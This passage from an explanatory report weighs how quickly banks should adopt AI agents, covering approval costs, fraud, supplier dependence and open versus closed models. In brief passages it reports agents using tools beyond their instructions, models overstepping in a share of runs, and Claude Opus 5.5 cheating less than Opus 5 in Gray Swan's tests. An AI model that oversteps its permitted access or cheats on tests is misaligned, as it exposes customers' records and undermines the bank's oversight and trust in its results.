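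A general slowdown after July is therefore hard to find. It is quite plausible that risk committees are taking longer to approve the newest models, which outsiders would hardly notice, but the only evidence so far is one unnamed person's account.

### Other reasons to slow down or switch

Many banks had more ordinary problems with agents. KPMG (2026) found in a second-quarter survey of the banking industry that most organisations were still piloting agents. Unready data, limited access and complex systems were holding them back.

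Cost also matters, especially for agents that work for a long time. The Canadian bank CIBC paid roughly $3 per employee a month for the first version of its AI platform. The new version can work on a research task for 45 minutes and costs much more, and the bank hopes the average will move towards $25. At that price, the bank would pay $500,000 a month for the 20,000 employees who may eventually use it, compared with about $60,000 at the old price. Keeping agents' runs short may therefore save a bank money as well as limit risk.

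Political risk has pushed some banks to look for other AI suppliers. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* describes temporary US government restrictions on non-US users' access to Anthropic's most powerful models. Foreign banks feared abruptly losing access to such models in future. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO has since chosen to work with the French AI company Mistral, partly to reduce its dependence on technology from outside Europe. The access restrictions explain little about US banks' choices at home.

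Any bank has to worry about depending on one supplier, and banks were already using a wider range of suppliers before July. Microsoft's share of the AI uses that Evident tracks fell from 37% in early 2024 to 18% in the second quarter of 2026. If a US bank moved some work away from OpenAI this autumn, the reason might be the break-in, the price or a wish for a second supplier.

### The price of approval

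Deloitte argues that putting a human at every step of an agent's work could defeat the purpose of having the agent. The time the loan-file agent saves depends heavily on which steps need approval. Suppose the invented bank handles 120 files a day, and an employee takes 45 minutes to assemble each one by hand. The agent takes 40 steps per file, and only three of them change anything. Approving a step takes one minute if the agent is only reading and two minutes if it is changing something.

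| Arrangement | Approval time per file | Staff time saved per day | What a fault could affect before anyone approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every step | 43 minutes | 4 hours | Almost nothing |
| Approval for the three changes | 6 minutes | 78 hours | The privacy of one applicant's records |
| No approval, access to one application at a time | None | 90 hours | One file in each run |
| No approval, access to all customers | None | 90 hours | Any borrower's records or file |

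Most of the time saved comes from letting the agent read records without asking permission, which is fairly safe if it can open only one applicant's. Access to all customers' records helps only in unusual cases, such as when a business partner has guaranteed a loan, and the bank can handle those as separate requests.

Dropping the last three approvals would save another 12 hours a day, worth $150,000 a year at $50 an hour and 250 working days. If those approvals would stop a fault that leads to $5 million of bad loans, dropping them would save money only if such a fault occurred less than once in about 33 years. The bank can't know whether faults are that rare in an agent it launched last spring.

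The best measured results also come from an assistant that couldn't act without approval. The security assistant from Exeter Finance and Tyson Foods that American Banker described cut detection time by more than a third. It gathered evidence that analysts would otherwise have had to find in five to seven tools. The engineers said the gains were in gathering evidence and drafting, "not in the autonomous response", and they kept a rule of "no gate, no action". Banks' security teams do much the same work.

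Approval is harder to combine with speed in fraud detection. An instant payment goes through within seconds, so an agent that has to wait for a person can't stop it. The bank has to let the agent act without approval and limit what it can do, for example by letting it delay payments but never send them.

### How fast to move

The first argument for moving faster is that AI could save banks money. *Banking's agentic AI opportunity*, by Imregun, Segev and colleagues, projects that banks could cut costs by 15 to 20% if customers adopt AI at a moderate pace. The projection comes from McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises banks on such projects. Actual results are harder to find, since banks disclosed an outcome for only 27% of the AI uses they announced in the second quarter, down from 41% in the first. AI also may not reduce banks' wage bills. Jamie Dimon said in July that AI had allowed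 JPMorgan Chase to shrink some teams by as much as 40%, but the bank moved the people to other jobs and its headcount rose by 1% over the year.

Delay can also cost customers money. Suppose criminals attempt $30,000 of fraud an hour at the invented bank, and a newer model would stop 85% of it instead of 80%. Each hour without that model would let through another $1,500 of fraud, or about $6.5 million over six months.

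A bank that avoids the latest AI models may have to defend itself against criminals who use them. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*.

Bank executives disagree about how much they would lose to competitors by waiting. BNY's chief executive, Robin Vince, calls AI an increasingly important way for a bank to stand out. Dimon says "You don't uniquely benefit from AI", because competitors can use the same models. S&P Global Ratings is closer to Vince. It expects the next three to five years to be decisive and thinks the banks that do well could gain lasting advantages, though it also warns that hype could lead to poor investments. Dimon is probably right that a bank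 that waits can buy the same models later, but it would still be behind a competitor that had spent three years rebuilding its mortgage process.

The case for moving slower is that mistakes with customers' money are expensive and can take a long time to appear. Faraz Shafiq, Wells Fargo's chief AI products and solutions officer, pointed out that a bank may not learn for five years that a loan was a mistake. An agent that misjudges borrowers could prepare thousands of bad loans before the first defaults reveal the problem. Customers' trust is also slow to recover, and a customer whose savings went to the wrong account may leave even if the bank returns all the money.

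Some of the possible damage would fall on other banks. If many banks use the same model, a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day, and they might all need to switch to their backups at once. No single bank would bear all the damage from such a failure, so each has a reason to move faster than is good for the system. Anand and colleagues linked regulators' closer scrutiny of AI in October to growing fears for financial stability.

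Moving quickly makes the most sense where a person can check the result the same day and the agent has little access, as with EricaAssist, but lending decisions and payments warrant more caution. Good controls can also speed up adoption later, which is one reason JPMorgan Chase gives for wanting minimum standards for AI suppliers.

### Changing the model

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Cao (2026) argued in *OpenAI's security incident offers 3 lessons for banks* that the break-in gave bank executives reason to rethink some of their technology choices. One is whether to use a closed model, which only its developer can inspect or modify, or an open one that the bank can run itself.

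Capital One is the clearest example of a bank that favours open models. It was a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched later in July to build open-source tools for finding and fixing AI security flaws. PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* lists more than 35 founding members, including Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Very few of them are banks. Capital One also released VulnHunter, its own tool for finding software vulnerabilities, for anyone to inspect and use.

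Capital One already started with open models and customised them heavily before the break-in, and it still uses closed models where it most needs their greater capability. Nvidia says the world needs both kinds, though it has a commercial interest in the matter because banks that run their own models need chips.

The best argument for open models is Hugging Face's investigation, which depended on one (GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai) after commercial models refused to help. A bank in the same position would want a model that no supplier could block. Running an open model would also let it keep evidence containing customers' data on its own machines. The bank would decide when to change versions, so a supplier's update couldn't suddenly change how its agents behave.

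PYMNTS also notes that banks have to explain automated decisions to examiners, which is difficult with a closed model. An open model only partly solves this. The bank can rerun a loan file on the same version of the model and test what changes the answer, but the billions of numbers inside the model aren't an explanation that a borrower could understand.

The main objection is that a different model with the same access can do the same damage. Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer at the Singaporean bank DBS, said that a model with access to two tools will probably use both even if the bank tells it to use only one. Brij Kishore Pandey, an engineer at Wells Fargo, said that "system prompts are not security boundaries", referring to the standing instructions a company gives a model. His example of a real control was a blocked network route, which works whichever model the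 agent uses.

Suppose the invented bank replaces a model that oversteps in 4% of runs with one that does so in 1%. It will have a quarter as many incidents, a worthwhile improvement. But if the agent can open the records of 50,000 borrowers, one incident can still expose all of them. If each run is limited to one applicant, an incident can expose only that applicant's records.

Avoiding the latest models could make an agent less safe. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, so a bank that put off that upgrade would have kept the model that cheated more. The bank still has to test any new version with the agent's actual tools and permissions. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for technology auditors, told Daly that a company should reassess its controls whenever it updates a model, connects a new tool, changes a prompt or gives an agent a broader task, and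 should match the effort to the risk. For the loan-file agent, switching from a closed model to an open one would probably mean running all 3,000 invented files again.
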